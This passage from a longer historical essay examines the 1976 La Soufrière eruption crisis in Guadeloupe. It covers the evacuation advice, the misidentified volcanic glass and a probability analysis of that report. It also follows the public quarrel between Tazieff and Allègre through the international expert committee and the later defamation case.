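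He thought volcanologists should learn from gas instead, because gas drives eruptions, and should spend their time at the dozen or so volcanoes that erupt almost constantly. This was a reasonable research programme, but it was weak support for a confident forecast in 1976, because he wrote in the same paper that gas studies had hardly started, reliable data were extremely scarce and their interpretation was at a very early stage. If rising magma was hard to detect at volcanoes like La Soufrière, failing to detect it was only mildly reassuring. His sixth argument was itself a very simple model of the volcano's interior.

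### The advice to leave

Feuillard's warnings were measured. The timeline in Hincks and colleagues shows him changing his mind several times as the earthquakes continued. On 23 April 1976 he told officials that the situation was serious but not critical, and that nothing was likely to happen for four months on the current trend. A week later he said that an eruption was probable in July or August if the unrest went on. After the first explosion, on 8 July, he said it posed no immediate danger. By mid-August he was recommending evacuation. By 8 October, with the earthquakes weaker and no magma in the ash, he had agreed that much of the evacuated area could reopen.

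Tomblin was the only one of the scientists to leave a numerical estimate from before the evacuation. On 10 August he put the probability that magma was present at 0.25, and the probability of a large eruption, if it was, at 0.5. Assuming that a large eruption would need magma, the overall probability was

0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125,

or one in eight. Hincks and colleagues do not say what period these figures covered or what Tomblin counted as large, so they are hard to compare with Tazieff's near-zero probability, which applied to a matter of days. But Tomblin evidently thought it three times as likely that there was no magma as that there was. His best guess about the volcano was therefore the same as Tazieff's. What separated them was how much weight to give to the less likely possibility.

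He had reason to worry. His unit calculated how much energy the earthquakes released in each ten-day period, and the Global Volcanism Program printed the results. The energy doubled between mid-July and late July, then more than doubled again by 6 August. It rose about fourteenfold in the following ten days, although that period includes the strongest earthquake of the crisis, which came the day after the evacuation. The figures showed that something underground was intensifying, but not that it would reach the surface. They therefore did not support the argument of one volcanologist, whom Tazieff quotes without naming, that after so much accumulated energy "nothing but a catastrophe could follow".

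Brousse was more certain than Tomblin. He had visited the volcano in July, and when he returned on 13 August he supported Feuillard and Tomblin. He thought that the unrest was serious and escalating, that there was magma at depth, and that an eruption might be imminent. On 16 August he reported magmatic gases and said he expected an explosion of 30 megatons.

On 15 August, the three men jointly told officials that the process was irreversible and that a pyroclastic flow could strike anywhere. This sounds much more confident than the group's only recorded estimate, made by Tomblin five days earlier, which put the chance of a large eruption at one in eight. Tomblin may have raised his probabilities sharply after events such as the powerful ash eruption on 12 August and the reports of fresh glass, or the joint statement may have left out his doubts.

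### Allègre came later

Many accounts present the evacuation as a dispute between Tazieff and Allègre. In Akarinohon's *La Grande Soufriere*, a copy of the English Wikipedia article, Allègre argues for evacuating and Tazieff says the volcano is harmless. The prefect then decides to evacuate as a precaution.

Neither Allègre nor Tazieff was in Guadeloupe when the prefect ordered the evacuation. Allègre arrived nearly two weeks later, on 28 August according to Hincks and colleagues or the 27th according to Varet, and Tazieff returned on the 29th. Allègre had been director of IPGP since 8 August, and somebody may have consulted him in Paris, but Hincks and colleagues record no advice from him before he arrived.

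Feuillard, Brousse and Tomblin advised evacuation. Beauducel and Besson name only Brousse and Tomblin, but Hincks and colleagues include Feuillard in the statement of 15 August, and Varet also says he supported evacuation. Varet lists Allègre among those who advised it too, but the dates Varet gives make this unlikely.

The confusion had begun by 1977, when Maurice Mattauer, the president of the French geological society, sent colleagues a circular complaining that Tazieff's supporters were directing all their attacks at Allègre. In a passage that Sabroux's article reprints, he wrote that people were forgetting Brousse and Tomblin. He was right about this, even though he was organising a campaign in Allègre's defence.

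Allègre's real disagreement with Tazieff was over whether people could go back. On 31 August, the day after an explosion injured him, Tazieff said that people could return to work during the day without immediate risk. Allègre disagreed in an official report of 15 September, written with G. Aubert, the assistant director of the national institute for astronomy and geophysics. According to Hincks and colleagues' summary, Allègre and Aubert thought the evidence ruled out any optimistic interpretation. They thought major events were likely within weeks or months, and they could not exclude an outcome that would threaten the population.

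That last point was hardly controversial. Tazieff had said much the same in April, and it is true of almost any restless volcano. Allègre and Aubert made the important claim, that major events were likely, while the reports of fresh glass were still accepted. Within a week, Allègre told the prefect that there was no fresh glass.

Their forecast also covered a much longer period than Tazieff's. A volcano can be safe for the next few days and still be dangerous over the next few months, so both forecasts could in principle have been right. The evacuees needed to know whether anyone could tell when the safe days were ending.

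### How much warning?

Tazieff was confident there would be time to act. In the conclusion of his July report, he increased the minimum delay from two days to several. In 1979, he went further and wrote that no volcanic catastrophe yet observed had come at the very start of an eruption, and that there were always days, weeks or months in which to protect people. He added that fewer than one in several hundred eruptions endangered people nearby.

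The regional record gives less support to Tazieff's two-day rule. Of the 16 historical eruptions in the count that Feuillard and colleagues cite, at least two produced devastating pyroclastic flows within two days. All 16 were at volcanoes with a recent geological record of such flows, so they are a better comparison for La Soufrière than all the world's eruptions, many of which are harmless flows of runny lava. Tomblin was a source for the count. It dates from after the crisis, but he had co-written a catalogue of the region's active volcanoes in 1966, so he probably knew many of the cases when he gave his advice.

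Other specialists also rejected the idea of a dependable delay before an eruption's most violent phase. *Overview and Recommendations*, the opening chapter of a 1984 National Academies Press volume on explosive volcanism, concludes that this phase has no established timing and can come at the start of an eruption or at any point up to several years later.

The regional count is a limited argument for evacuating in August, though, because it measures time from the start of the eruption, and La Soufrière had started erupting on 8 July. By 15 August the first two days were long past, and the important question was how quickly an eruption that had begun with steam could turn magmatic.

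Beauducel and Besson list four later cases in which a magmatic eruption followed phreatic (steam) explosions. The gap was about 50 days at Mount St Helens in 1980, 67 days at Pinatubo in the Philippines in 1991, four months on Montserrat in 1995 and six months at Unzen in Japan in 1990–91. Counting the same intervals from 8 July 1976 gives dates between the end of August and January. Nobody in 1976 could have known this, and because all four eruptions turned magmatic, they can't be used to estimate how often that happens. But they support Tazieff's view that people often have weeks to prepare after steam explosions begin. They also show that five weeks of steam without magma did not prove the volcano was safe.

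A long interval is useful only if someone can recognise when it is about to end. At Mount St Helens, scientists had two months of earthquakes and small explosions to install instruments, but they could say only that the sideways blast that opened the main eruption was possible. At La Soufrière, the explosion of 8 July had surprised everyone. Tomblin had some faith in instruments. According to *Scientists & Instruments*, from the online history project Curating Crises, he was confident during an earlier eruption on St Vincent that earthquakes would give at least 24 hours' notice of an explosion.

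Whether one or two days' warning would have been enough depended on how fast people could leave. Officials had allowed three days for an evacuation. If they needed that long, even Tazieff's two-day minimum was too short, and his forecast could not justify leaving everyone at home until the first signs of magma. But most of the evacuees left on 15 August in little more than twelve hours, so two days would probably have been enough, and one day might have been. This assumes that the scientists recognised the signs at once and agreed about them, and that the prefect acted immediately. The fast departures also took place largely in daylight. Tazieff had written that everyone was exceptionally lucky in July, because people had fled in daylight and good weather.

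One possible compromise was to let people stay but prepare them to leave at short notice. Sabroux thought Tazieff's reassurance should have come with solid guarantees about how the alarm would work, and that it fell far short of this. He also doubted that the 1976 monitoring network could have given early enough warning of a major eruption. Officials eventually adopted a similar compromise, with daytime access and warning sirens, but they only began installing the sirens at the end of September.

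## How did misidentified volcanic glass come to matter so much?

Fresh glass in the ash, formed from new magma, would have been the clearest sign that the steam explosions were about to turn magmatic. Scientists started reporting such glass on 12 August 1976, the day the evacuation began. They put its share of the ash at 40%, and later at 85% for the explosion of 30 August. Both figures were badly wrong, but the prefect did not hear this until 20 September.

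### Why glass suggested magma

When molten rock cools quickly, it sets as glass because crystals do not have time to grow. Exploding magma produces a lot of glass, often full of holes left by gas bubbles. Scientists reported this bubbly kind of glass in August.

Glass does not usually last long in the wet, hot interior of a volcano like La Soufrière. Feuillard and colleagues explain that the clay in the 1976 ash is typical of rock altered by acid fluids at 100 to 200 °C, and such fluids turn glass into clay. Unaltered glass from inside the dome was therefore unlikely to be old. If the glass was new, magma had to be close enough to the surface for the steam blasts to carry off pieces of it.

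This reasoning is weak because old glass can survive wherever the hot fluids have not reached it. The problem was easy to miss because "fresh" can mean either unaltered or newly erupted. A scientist with a good enough microscope can see that glass is unaltered, but has to infer that it is new.

In August scientists had little other evidence, because the earthquake depths were uncertain and nobody had useful measurements of ground swelling. Hincks and colleagues write that the single observation of glass therefore had a pivotal influence on how scientists managed the crisis.

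### How scientists examine ash

Feuillard and colleagues report that the ash had a median grain size of 10 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre, thinner than most human hairs. Through a hand lens that magnifies ten times, even the larger of these grains look less than half a millimetre across, big enough to show their colour and whether they shine but little else.

An optical microscope is better because, between two crossed polarising filters, most crystals light up while glass stays dark. But a lump of tiny clay flakes can also look dark or nearly dark, and this ash was full of muddy lumps.

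A scanning electron microscope shows the shape of a grain's surface in much more detail, so the curved walls of broken bubbles are easier to tell from clay flakes. An electron microprobe fires a narrow beam at one spot on a grain and measures the X-rays that come back, which give its chemical composition. With both instruments, scientists can usually tell whether a grain is glass, but they can't directly measure how old it is. To judge its age, they also have to compare it with glass from the volcano's older deposits.

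### From 40% to none

The timeline in Hincks and colleagues lists the 40% figure under both 12 and 13 August. Officials evacuated Matouba and part of Saint-Claude on the evening of the 12th, possibly before they had heard about the glass. The ash and earthquakes that day may have been reason enough. By the time the prefect ordered everyone out on the 15th, the report could have circulated for at least two days. Komorowski and colleagues call the reported glass a key observation behind the evacuation, alongside other evidence that pressure was building in the volcano.

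The 85% figure came on 31 August, the day after the explosion that injured Tazieff. *Phreatic Eruption Clouds*, a study by Heiken, Crowe and colleagues from the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States, reports that this ash felt cool, fine-grained and very sticky to the people it fell on at the summit. Fine ash cools quickly in the air, so its temperature proves little. But very sticky ash is more likely to be wet clay than glass, so the stickiness alone was a reason to doubt the figure.

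Three days later the island's elected council said the situation was still critical and recommended continuing the evacuation for another 30 days. Allègre and Aubert's pessimistic report followed on 15 September. Despite the supposed glass, the prefect reopened two outer areas that same day on the basis of a new risk map.

On 19 September the Los Alamos team reported finding no fresh glass at all. According to the timeline, this result was for the ash of 8 July. If so, it did not by itself contradict the August reports, because scientists had said all along that the July ash contained no new magma. But Allègre arrived in Guadeloupe the same day and told the scientific team that there was no fresh glass, and he told the prefect the next day. On 21 September the French atomic energy commission reported no evidence of new magmatic gas either, and on 12 October Los Alamos confirmed that the ash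 had no magmatic components.

The correction reached the prefect 39 days after the first report and 20 days after the second. Allègre passed it on within a day of telling the other scientists, so almost all the delay came earlier, when no one had properly checked the figures.

Somebody may have had doubts sooner and kept quiet. The science journalist Martine Barrère investigated the affair for the magazine *La Recherche* in January 1977. According to Sabroux's summary, she found that scientists had hidden data, and had published and stood by unverified results that turned out to be false. He does not say which results she meant, but the second finding fits the misidentified glass.

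On 5 October Tazieff publicly attacked IPGP over the report. The prefect had already known about the mistake for two weeks, so the attack did not prompt the correction, but it made the error harder for the institute to ignore. Sabroux gives more credit to Léon Steinmetz, the seismologist Allègre put in charge of the scientific team at the end of September. Steinmetz publicly admitted some errors, including the institute's own, and Sabroux thinks this shortened the evacuation.

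In his 1979 paper, Tazieff writes that the ash supposedly contained 60% fresh glass, citing a 1976 report by Allègre. This figure may refer to a different sample, or it may be a rough average of the two earlier ones.

### What was really in the ash

Feuillard and colleagues later put the share of unaltered glass at less than 10%. They attribute the higher figures to cursory examination at the observatory, where somebody mistook lumps of clay for glass. If the 10% limit applies to the ash of 12 August, at least three-quarters of the glass reported in it was something else. For the ash of 30 August, the proportion would be nearly nine-tenths.

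This explanation is credible because the people giving it had little to gain from it. Feuillard ran the observatory and Allègre ran the institute that owned it. But they do not name whoever examined the samples. Most of the paper's authors also worked in Paris, so it may have suited them to say the mistake was made in Guadeloupe.

It is also unclear who kept the original samples. At least two laboratories had ash from the right dates. Los Alamos studied 20 samples from 12 eruptions between 12 August and 1 November. In Paris, IPGP's geochemists analysed ash from several days in August, including the 12th and the 30th. In November, two other scientists, M. Semet and N. Shimizu, reported on ash from August and September that they had examined with an electron microscope and a microprobe.

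The Paris results provide a check on the percentages. The geochemists measured the proportions of lead isotopes, which vary between batches of magma, and found them the same on 12 and 30 August, within the margin of error. If the share of new magma had risen from 40% to 85% between those dates, the proportions should have changed, unless the new magma was chemically almost identical to the old rock. Feuillard and colleagues concluded that the ash probably came from a single layer of old rock below the dome.

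That left the small amount of real glass. Scientists at first considered that it might be new magma, and gave up the idea after finding similar material close to the volcano. There is still some disagreement about its exact origin:

- Hincks and colleagues trace it to pumice from the eruption of about 1530, which lay beneath the later deposits.
- Heiken and colleagues thought it came from the glassy material between the crystals in the dome's lava.
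- Westercamp (1977), in *Levés géologiques, évaluation et zonation des risques volcaniques à la Soufrière*, attributed it to the last liquid left in old lavas as they crystallised.

Heiken and colleagues, Feuillard and colleagues, and Hincks and colleagues all agree that the glass was old, but they do not quite agree on whether it was altered. Heiken and colleagues wrote that every piece they found showed some alteration, yet the other two papers cite theirs as evidence for unaltered glass.

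Westercamp argued that the glass could not be ordinary new magma because it was 72 to 73% silica, far more than the volcano's usual lavas contain. But crystals growing in new magma also leave a silica-rich liquid behind, so glass from a fresh eruption could have had much the same composition.

More importantly, he pointed out that unaltered glass survives in lavas of any age across Basse-Terre and the neighbouring islands, as long as the rock around it is also unaltered. A steam explosion that breaks up old rock can therefore easily throw out a little unaltered glass, so finding some is only weak evidence of new magma.

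A simple comparison might have exposed both mistakes in August. Scientists already had ash from 8 July, which they agreed was old rock. Somebody could have given the same examiner unlabelled samples from both months and asked for an estimate of the glass in each. If the examiner had also found 40% glass in the July samples, scientists would have known the method was at fault.

### How much was the report worth?

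On 10 August, Tomblin put the probability that magma was present at 0.25. From this estimate, we can work out roughly how far a report of glass should have changed people's minds. For simplicity, the example below treats 0.25 as the probability that magma was near the surface. The other inputs are illustrative, since nobody measured them.

Suppose scientists have a 0.6 chance of reporting a large amount of fresh glass if magma is near. The chance is only 0.6 because the steam blasts might not reach the magma. The other number needed is the chance of a mistaken report, in which scientists report the same thing when no magma is near.

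Bayes' theorem compares the two ways in which the report could come about. If careful laboratory work has reduced the chance of a mistaken report to 0.02, the probability of magma after the report is

(0.25 × 0.6) / (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.02) = 0.15 / 0.165 ≈ 0.91.

If the examination was hurried and the chance of a mistaken report was 0.4, the probability is

(0.25 × 0.6) / (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4) = 0.15 / 0.45 ≈ 0.33.

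Tomblin also put the chance of a large eruption, if magma was present, at 0.5. Keeping that figure fixed gives the last column of this table:

| Chance of a mistaken report | Probability of magma | Probability of a large eruption |
|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

So the same report could raise the chance of a large eruption from one in eight to almost one in two, or only to one in six, depending on how reliable the examination was. Hincks and colleagues later did a much fuller calculation of this kind, with glass as one of several inputs.

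For a quick examination at the observatory, 0.02 is hard to defend, given how much clay was in the ash and how common old glass is on the island. But 0.4 may be too high, because scientists had also examined the July ash and had not reported any new magma in it. Even at 0.2, the report would have doubled Tomblin's probability. It was reasonable to take the report seriously in mid-August, when there had been no time for laboratory work, but much less reasonable to leave it unchecked for another month.

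The second report should have added very little, because somebody who mistakes clay for glass on 12 August will probably do so again on 31 August, and a second reading by the same method mostly repeats the first. If the two reports had been independent, each with a 0.02 chance of being mistaken, they would have raised the probability of magma above 0.99. A reading from a different laboratory with better instruments would have been much stronger evidence.

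By the same method, withdrawing the reports only returns the probability of magma to 0.25. A careful examination that finds no fresh glass lowers it further, to about 0.12 on the figures for good laboratory work, but does not rule magma out. Heiken and colleagues concluded that new magma had not driven the explosions directly, but still thought that magma arriving at depth might have heated the groundwater and set them off.

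## Why did the disagreement become a public quarrel, and how did it end?

By the end of September 1976, scientists had withdrawn the main evidence for magma near the surface and the earthquakes were weakening, so there was less to disagree about than in August. Yet the quarrel intensified. IPGP removed Tazieff in October, he and Allègre argued on national television on 11 November, and the two camps were still in court in 1980.

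The fullest accounts of the quarrel come from Sabroux and Varet, who had both worked with Tazieff, although Varet had also been Brousse's assistant at Orsay in the 1960s. Documents from the other side include Allègre's letter to Tazieff and a circular by one of Allègre's allies. *Le politiste face aux volcans* (2021) is a later study by Devès, Ribémont and Komorowski, two of whom have ties to IPGP.

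### A demand for no deaths

On 22 May, the President asked for a policy of zero risk, a standard no volcanologist could meet. Beauducel and Besson give his demand as "zero fatality". Under that rule, a one in eight chance of a large eruption, which was Tomblin's estimate, required an evacuation, but so would a one in a hundred chance. Anyone who wanted people to stay at home had to say that there was practically no danger. The rule made cautious answers of little use, but it only partly explains the quarrel, because Tazieff and Brousse both tended to speak in certainties anyway.

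The government had political reasons for wanting no deaths. Sabroux says officials were obsessed with Martinique in 1902, when, by his account, the authorities forced a terrified population to stay in Saint-Pierre. In *Disaster Prediction and Political Decision*, a proposal for a book about the crisis written in about 1979, the American political scientist Alfred de Grazia noted an argument then current in France that critics would have accused the government of racism if it had not evacuated people and the volcano had killed them, since most were black.

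Sabroux also repeats the writer Daniel Maximin's claim that an intelligence official said the eruption should kill only "the idea of independence". Sabroux admits that the wording may be apocryphal, so the remark is poor evidence of what officials thought.

### How forecasts became certainties

On the day of the evacuation, according to Sabroux, the local daily *France-Antilles* ran the headline "Nous courons à la catastrophe" (we are heading for catastrophe) across seven columns of its front page. It also raised the possibility of an explosion as powerful as several atomic bombs. The headline's wording apparently came from the scientists, not the newspaper. Devès and colleagues reproduce a statement the experts gave the prefect on 15 August that ends with the same sentence.

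The rest of the statement was a little more careful. The experts said that everything was happening "as if" magma had been rising for a year, and that a pyroclastic flow "could" strike anywhere. The headline writer left these qualifications out of the conclusion. Devès and colleagues take the text from a chronology published in 2006, so the wording may come from press reports.

The day before, the scientific team had agreed that the situation was serious but posed no immediate danger. Devès and colleagues say that the experts in charge reassessed their position overnight, but do not say what changed their minds.

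The prefect's statement was more extreme. On 16 August he put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000. Taken literally, this was not absurd, because the volcano had already exploded five times and was very likely to do so again. But he had just moved 73,000 people from their homes, and they would naturally have taken him to mean that a disaster was almost certain. Tomblin's figures six days earlier had implied a seven in eight chance of no large eruption.

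Hincks and colleagues record no scientist giving a figure like the prefect's. But on the same day Brousse, the head of the government's scientific committee, said he expected a 30-megaton explosion, about 2,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The prefect was therefore no more alarmed than Brousse.

Statements like these were hard to take back. Sabroux writes that by the autumn neither the politicians nor the leading scientists wanted to lose face, and a prefect who had quoted odds of 1 in 10,000 could not easily let people go home a few weeks later.

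Richard Fiske of the US Geological Survey was in Guadeloupe that September and wrote about the crisis in the 1984 volume on explosive volcanism. Citing him, Komorowski and colleagues say the report of fresh glass led to a major controversy that the media reported widely. The glass report can't fully explain the quarrel, because scientists had already disagreed with Tazieff in July and the quarrel continued after the report was corrected.

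The overview of the National Academies Press volume draws broader lessons from the Caribbean crises and Mount St Helens. It attributes the problems to conflicting forecasts, simultaneous statements from several official bodies and distortion by the press. It also recommends that scientists without up-to-date information avoid reporters during an emergency.

### Tazieff comes back

Tazieff returned to Guadeloupe on 29 August, after about a month away, and immediately contradicted Brousse. Devès and colleagues record that he approved of the decision to evacuate but denied that a cataclysm was imminent. He told reporters that volcanology, like medicine, took a good touch, a cool head and experience in the field, and that laboratory studies were not enough. He also complained that people wanted a forecast that would require colossal resources, when his were ridiculously small.

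IPGP's other experts replied that volcanology was too uncertain to justify exposing the population to a serious risk. This did not really contradict Tazieff, since someone can think a disaster unlikely and still support an evacuation. But the press treated it as a fight, with *Paris Match* calling it "Tazieff contre Brousse" and joking that the volcanologists' little war was making as much noise as the volcano.

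Brousse and Tomblin, two of the three scientists who had advised the evacuation, left the island on 31 August, two days after Tazieff's return. Allègre, who had been director of IPGP for about three weeks and is not on record as having advised the evacuation, was left to defend it against a member of his own institute.

Varet claims that Allègre then forbade the scientists on the island to speak publicly, particularly about their doubts over the glass. If so, the ban may help explain why the mistake lasted until 19 September. But Varet gives no date for the ban and cites no document.

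### The struggle inside IPGP

On 6 September, eight days after Tazieff's return, Allègre wrote to him proposing to abolish the volcanology service. He planned to replace it with a service for the volcano observatories and a separate group of researchers from IPGP's laboratories who would respond to eruptions. He wrote that the plan would require administrative work and constant availability, which did not suit Tazieff's tastes or his many expeditions, and that Tazieff had recently said so himself.

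Allègre said he hoped the new group could still benefit from Tazieff's experience. But they would not discuss how until the group had members, a programme and a leader, which would take several months. Until then, Allègre would personally run the observatories and coordinate all of the institute's volcano work.

Allègre did not mention their disagreement about La Soufrière. The service was small and its head had spent most of August in Ecuador, so Allègre's case was reasonable taken by itself. The timing makes it less convincing, because he was reorganising the institute's volcano work during an emergency and taking over from someone who had just publicly contradicted the official advisers.

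He had also written about Tazieff very differently the day before. In a report he signed on 5 September, he described a very strong scientific team at La Soufrière and named Tazieff, as head of the volcanology service, among its experts. The judges in a later defamation case noted this in their ruling, *Arrêt du 28 janvier 1980* (Cour d'appel de Montpellier, 1980).

Sources give different dates for Tazieff's removal because it happened in stages. Allègre proposed it on 6 September, the formal decision followed on 5 October, and IPGP's scientific board dismissed him on 27 October. Tazieff then resigned from the institute. He had publicly attacked IPGP over the glass on 5 October, but it is not clear whether the attack or the formal decision came first.

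In 1981 an administrative tribunal annulled the decision of 5 October. In the passage Varet quotes, the tribunal held that even if Tazieff had failed in his duties, removing him was the wrong response, given the freedom a distinguished researcher should have. It therefore treated the removal as a punishment, whereas Allègre had presented it as a reorganisation. Tazieff did not want the post back because he would have been working under Allègre.

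Once Allègre had moved to replace Tazieff, what either man said about the volcano also affected who would run French volcanology. Varet reports that Tazieff accused Allègre of keeping officials frightened to get more equipment and strengthen his own position. Tazieff had a personal motive too, since he was losing his job to Allègre.

Allègre and Tazieff also disagreed about what a scientific adviser should do. In December 1976 the French science magazine *La Recherche* published an article by each of them, which Devès and colleagues summarise. Allègre argued that scientists should give officials all the information they need but should not decide whether to evacuate people or bring them back. Tazieff thought that measuring and interpreting were already political acts. He wrote that he had consciously taken a risk by not advising an evacuation, and that such risks were part of a volcanologist's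 job.

Allègre's principle was sensible, but the advisers had not followed it in August, when they told officials that the area had to be cleared. It was also hard to apply under a policy of zero risk. After Allègre and Aubert wrote on 15 September that the evidence ruled out any optimistic interpretation, the prefect could hardly have let people go home to Saint-Claude. Tazieff acknowledged more openly that a forecast often amounts to advice. But most of the risk he said he was taking would have fallen on the people who lived below the volcano.

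### Basse-Terre and Pointe-à-Pitre

The evacuation also became part of an old rivalry between Basse-Terre, the administrative capital, and Pointe-à-Pitre, the economic capital. A few years before the eruption, officials had begun moving the island's banana exports from Basse-Terre's harbour to the more sheltered one at Pointe-à-Pitre. The evacuation then kept Basse-Terre's residents away for months and moved many of them to the other side of the island.

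Sabroux writes that some people wanted to move the prefecture to Pointe-à-Pitre as well and gladly supported the zero-risk policy. In his view, the long evacuation allowed officials to redraw Guadeloupe's economic map without consulting the population. He also claims that its main purpose was to show Guadeloupeans that they were helpless without France.

He offers no document or witness to support this, and a benefit to Pointe-à-Pitre does not show that anyone prolonged the evacuation for that reason. The prefect's actions suggest otherwise, since he began reopening the outer parts of the zone within weeks and later asked for outside experts, who might well have told him to end the evacuation. But even if the suspicion was wrong, it could still affect how people heard scientific advice. Scientists could seem to be siding with Paris and Pointe-à-Pitre if they said the volcano was dangerous,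 or with the evacuees if they said it was safe.

De Grazia describes rumours of profiteering and political parties taking opposite sides. He also observes that scientists wanted a part in public decisions while staying out of the politics, and he doubts that they could do both.

### Agreement on the island

While Allègre and Tazieff fought over the institute, the scientists monitoring the volcano became less divided. Steinmetz, who led the team from the end of September, deserves some of the credit. The teams on the island were working from different hypotheses, and Sabroux writes that Steinmetz brought them together and revived scientific debate between them. His public admission of errors made it easier for the institute to change its advice. Sabroux adds that Steinmetz suffered for it, but does not say how.

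Other IPGP scientists were also becoming less worried. On 14 October B. Minster, who had led the team for two weeks in September, reported that no magma was involved and that the gas chemistry and earthquake depths were stable. He thought a sudden major eruption had become less likely, though he still advised caution. On 26 October Steinmetz supported reopening the area from Basse-Terre to Baillif.

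The next day, Steinmetz reported no evidence of magma and no immediate elevated risk, and the prefect let anyone enter the town of Basse-Terre during the day. IPGP's board dismissed Tazieff the same day. By then, the institute had largely accepted the view of the immediate danger that he had argued since August. He and Allègre still held their television debate two weeks later.

### The international committee

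On 8 October the prefect asked the Minister of the Interior for an international group of experts to analyse the situation and make recommendations. According to Devès and colleagues, he did so because the scientists could not resolve their disagreement and the press was giving it so much attention. Beauducel and Besson identify a more practical question behind the request, which was how much time there would be between clear warning signs and a dangerous eruption. This mattered because a full evacuation was thought to need three days.

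The committee took more than five weeks to meet, and the prefect did not wait for it. On 11 October he announced that he intended to reopen schools in Trois-Rivières and Capesterre on 8 November.

The committee met from 15 to 18 November under Frank Press, an American seismologist. Varet lists its members and where they worked, and several had some connection to the crisis or to the people involved:

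| Member | Affiliation | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Frank Press (chair) | US National Academy of Sciences | None recorded |
| S. Aramaki | Tokyo | None recorded |
| F. Barberi | Pisa | Had explored the Afar region of Ethiopia with Tazieff and Varet |
| J. Coulomb | IPGP | Belonged to the institute that Allègre directed |
| R. S. Fiske | US Geological Survey | Had called for careful monitoring at a press conference about the volcano on 29 September |
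| P. Gasparini | Naples | None recorded |
| C. Guillemin | French geological survey | His organisation had drawn the prefect's risk maps |
| G. Sigvaldason | Reykjavik | None recorded |

The committee had links to both camps, so it was not completely independent. But six of its eight members worked outside France, and no member had led the dispute.

The committee found that the direct risk was low and recommended that people return, but it also endorsed the August evacuation. According to Devès and colleagues, the committee thought the data available in mid-August had not allowed scientists to rule out magma. This endorsement is limited, because failing to rule out magma is very different from finding it likely. None of the accounts mentions a verdict on whether the evacuation should have lasted three months. Varet, writing as Tazieff's friend, leaves out the endorsement.

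Accounts differ on what the committee thought was happening underground. Devès and colleagues write that it favoured the phreatic explanation, citing Hincks and colleagues. But Hincks and colleagues list two possibilities, a phreatic eruption or one caused by magma intruding at depth, and Beauducel and Besson say that the committee kept both open. The committee therefore probably left the cause undecided. Devès and colleagues may mean only that it regarded the explosions themselves as steam-driven, which almost everyone accepted by then.

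The members also recommended better monitoring and better communication between scientists and the public. According to Varet, they wanted a permanent national committee to assess volcanic risks, and more money for volcanology research so that officials would continue to have more than one source of expertise.

### Why the committee did not need to decide who was right

In August, the advice had depended heavily on whether the steam came from an isolated pulse of heat or from rising magma. By mid-November, both explanations led to much the same advice, because even if magma had intruded at depth, there was no sign that it was still rising. The earthquakes were far weaker than in August, the ash contained no new magma, and the explosions had stopped on 10 November. The committee could therefore tell people to go home without saying what had caused the eruption.

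The experts' meeting was fortunate in its timing. If they had met in early September, they would have had to consider the strongest earthquakes of the crisis and a report that the latest ash was 85% fresh glass. They might have found the mistake in the report, but they could not have been nearly as reassuring about the earthquakes.

The committee also gave officials a way to change course without admitting a mistake. They could say that experts from five countries had approved both the evacuation and the return. This probably mattered more than any new scientific finding, because IPGP's own team had already reached a similar view. Steinmetz declared the crisis over on 17 November, the day before the committee finished, but because he worked for one side of the dispute, the prefect could not have relied on him alone to settle it. The government announced the return hours after the committee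 reported.

### Barrère's article and the courts

The quarrel continued after the committee ended the evacuation. In January 1977 *La Recherche* published Martine Barrère's investigation, "Imbroglio scientifico-politique à La Soufrière". She described hidden data, unverified results, and scientists and politicians who were unwilling to go back on their positions. In a passage that Sabroux quotes, she wrote that the young scientists sent to the island had seen how little scientific "truth" weighed against their bosses' power and the political and economic stakes.

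She had criticised politicians too, but the reaction came from scientists. Mattauer, as president of the French geological society, sent his circular to 26 colleagues and asked each of them to write to the magazine. He argued that the attack on Allègre was really an attack on IPGP and on the group modernising the earth sciences in France. He also warned that it could mean fewer new posts for young researchers, and called it an encouragement to charlatanism.

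Mattauer then set out what he called a scenario. He would write a general and dignified reply, since he would be signing as president of the society. The others would each use different arguments and send him their letters first so that he could suggest changes. Allègre was to stay in the background. The Cour d'appel de Montpellier lists some of the arguments Mattauer proposed, such as Tazieff's behaviour towards the press, whether Tazieff was a scientist at all, and whether a "pure" naturalist, old and out of date, belonged at IPGP (Tazieff was 62).

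The plan failed because Jobert, Allègre's predecessor at IPGP, was one of the 26. He left the circular where Steinmetz could see it, Steinmetz photocopied it, and a copy reached Barrère. In April 1977 *La Recherche* printed it alongside the replies. Sabroux calls the replies voluminous, but an editor's note published with his article says there were only three letters, including Mattauer's own.

The letter-writers, as quoted by Sabroux, accused Barrère of errors, untruths and a sensational style, and called her article harmful to the earth sciences. He does not say which errors they meant, so it is hard to judge whether their criticism was justified. He adds that Allègre afterwards discouraged IPGP's researchers from publishing in the magazine. Sabroux thinks the whole quarrel suited the politicians, because people argued about the experts and paid less attention to who had made the decisions.

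Tazieff sued Mattauer in June 1977, asking for 100,000 francs. Mattauer argued that his circular was confidential, was aimed at Barrère's article, and stayed within the normal limits of scientific debate. A court in Montpellier awarded Tazieff 5,000 francs in 1978, and both men appealed.

In January 1980 the appeal court again found that Mattauer had defamed Tazieff. It rejected Mattauer's claim that the circular was confidential, because he had sent it to workplaces across France without marking it as such. It also noted that he had named Tazieff at least nine times in a page and a half. The court reduced the damages to one franc, reasoning that money could not make up for this kind of harm, but ordered Mattauer to pay 5,000 francs towards Tazieff's legal costs.

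The judges said it was not their job to settle a scientific controversy. In their view, Mattauer was free to attack Tazieff's theories vehemently but not to deny that Tazieff was a scientist. As evidence of Tazieff's standing, they cited his 95 publications, his research post and the 22 lines about him in a Larousse encyclopaedia, none of which had any bearing on whether he had been right about the volcano.

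Varet is wrong to present the letter campaign as revenge for Tazieff's 1981 victory at the administrative tribunal, because *La Recherche* had published the letters four years earlier.

The government created the national committee on volcanic risks in 1983, and Tazieff was its first president.

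## Was magma rising in 1976?

The international committee did not decide whether magma had moved under La Soufrière, and researchers still disagree. Magma may have left its chamber and risen partway to the surface. It may have stayed where it was but released a burst of gas and heat. Or pressure may have built up in the hot groundwater near the surface without any change at depth. Magma was rising only in the first case, although some volcanologists also call the second a failed magmatic eruption.

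Beauducel and Besson point out that if magma did intrude in 1976, it is already about 2 km below the surface, so the next magmatic eruption could come with less warning.

### Extra heat from the chamber

Feuillard and colleagues called the crisis a "still-born magmatic eruption". They proposed this sequence:

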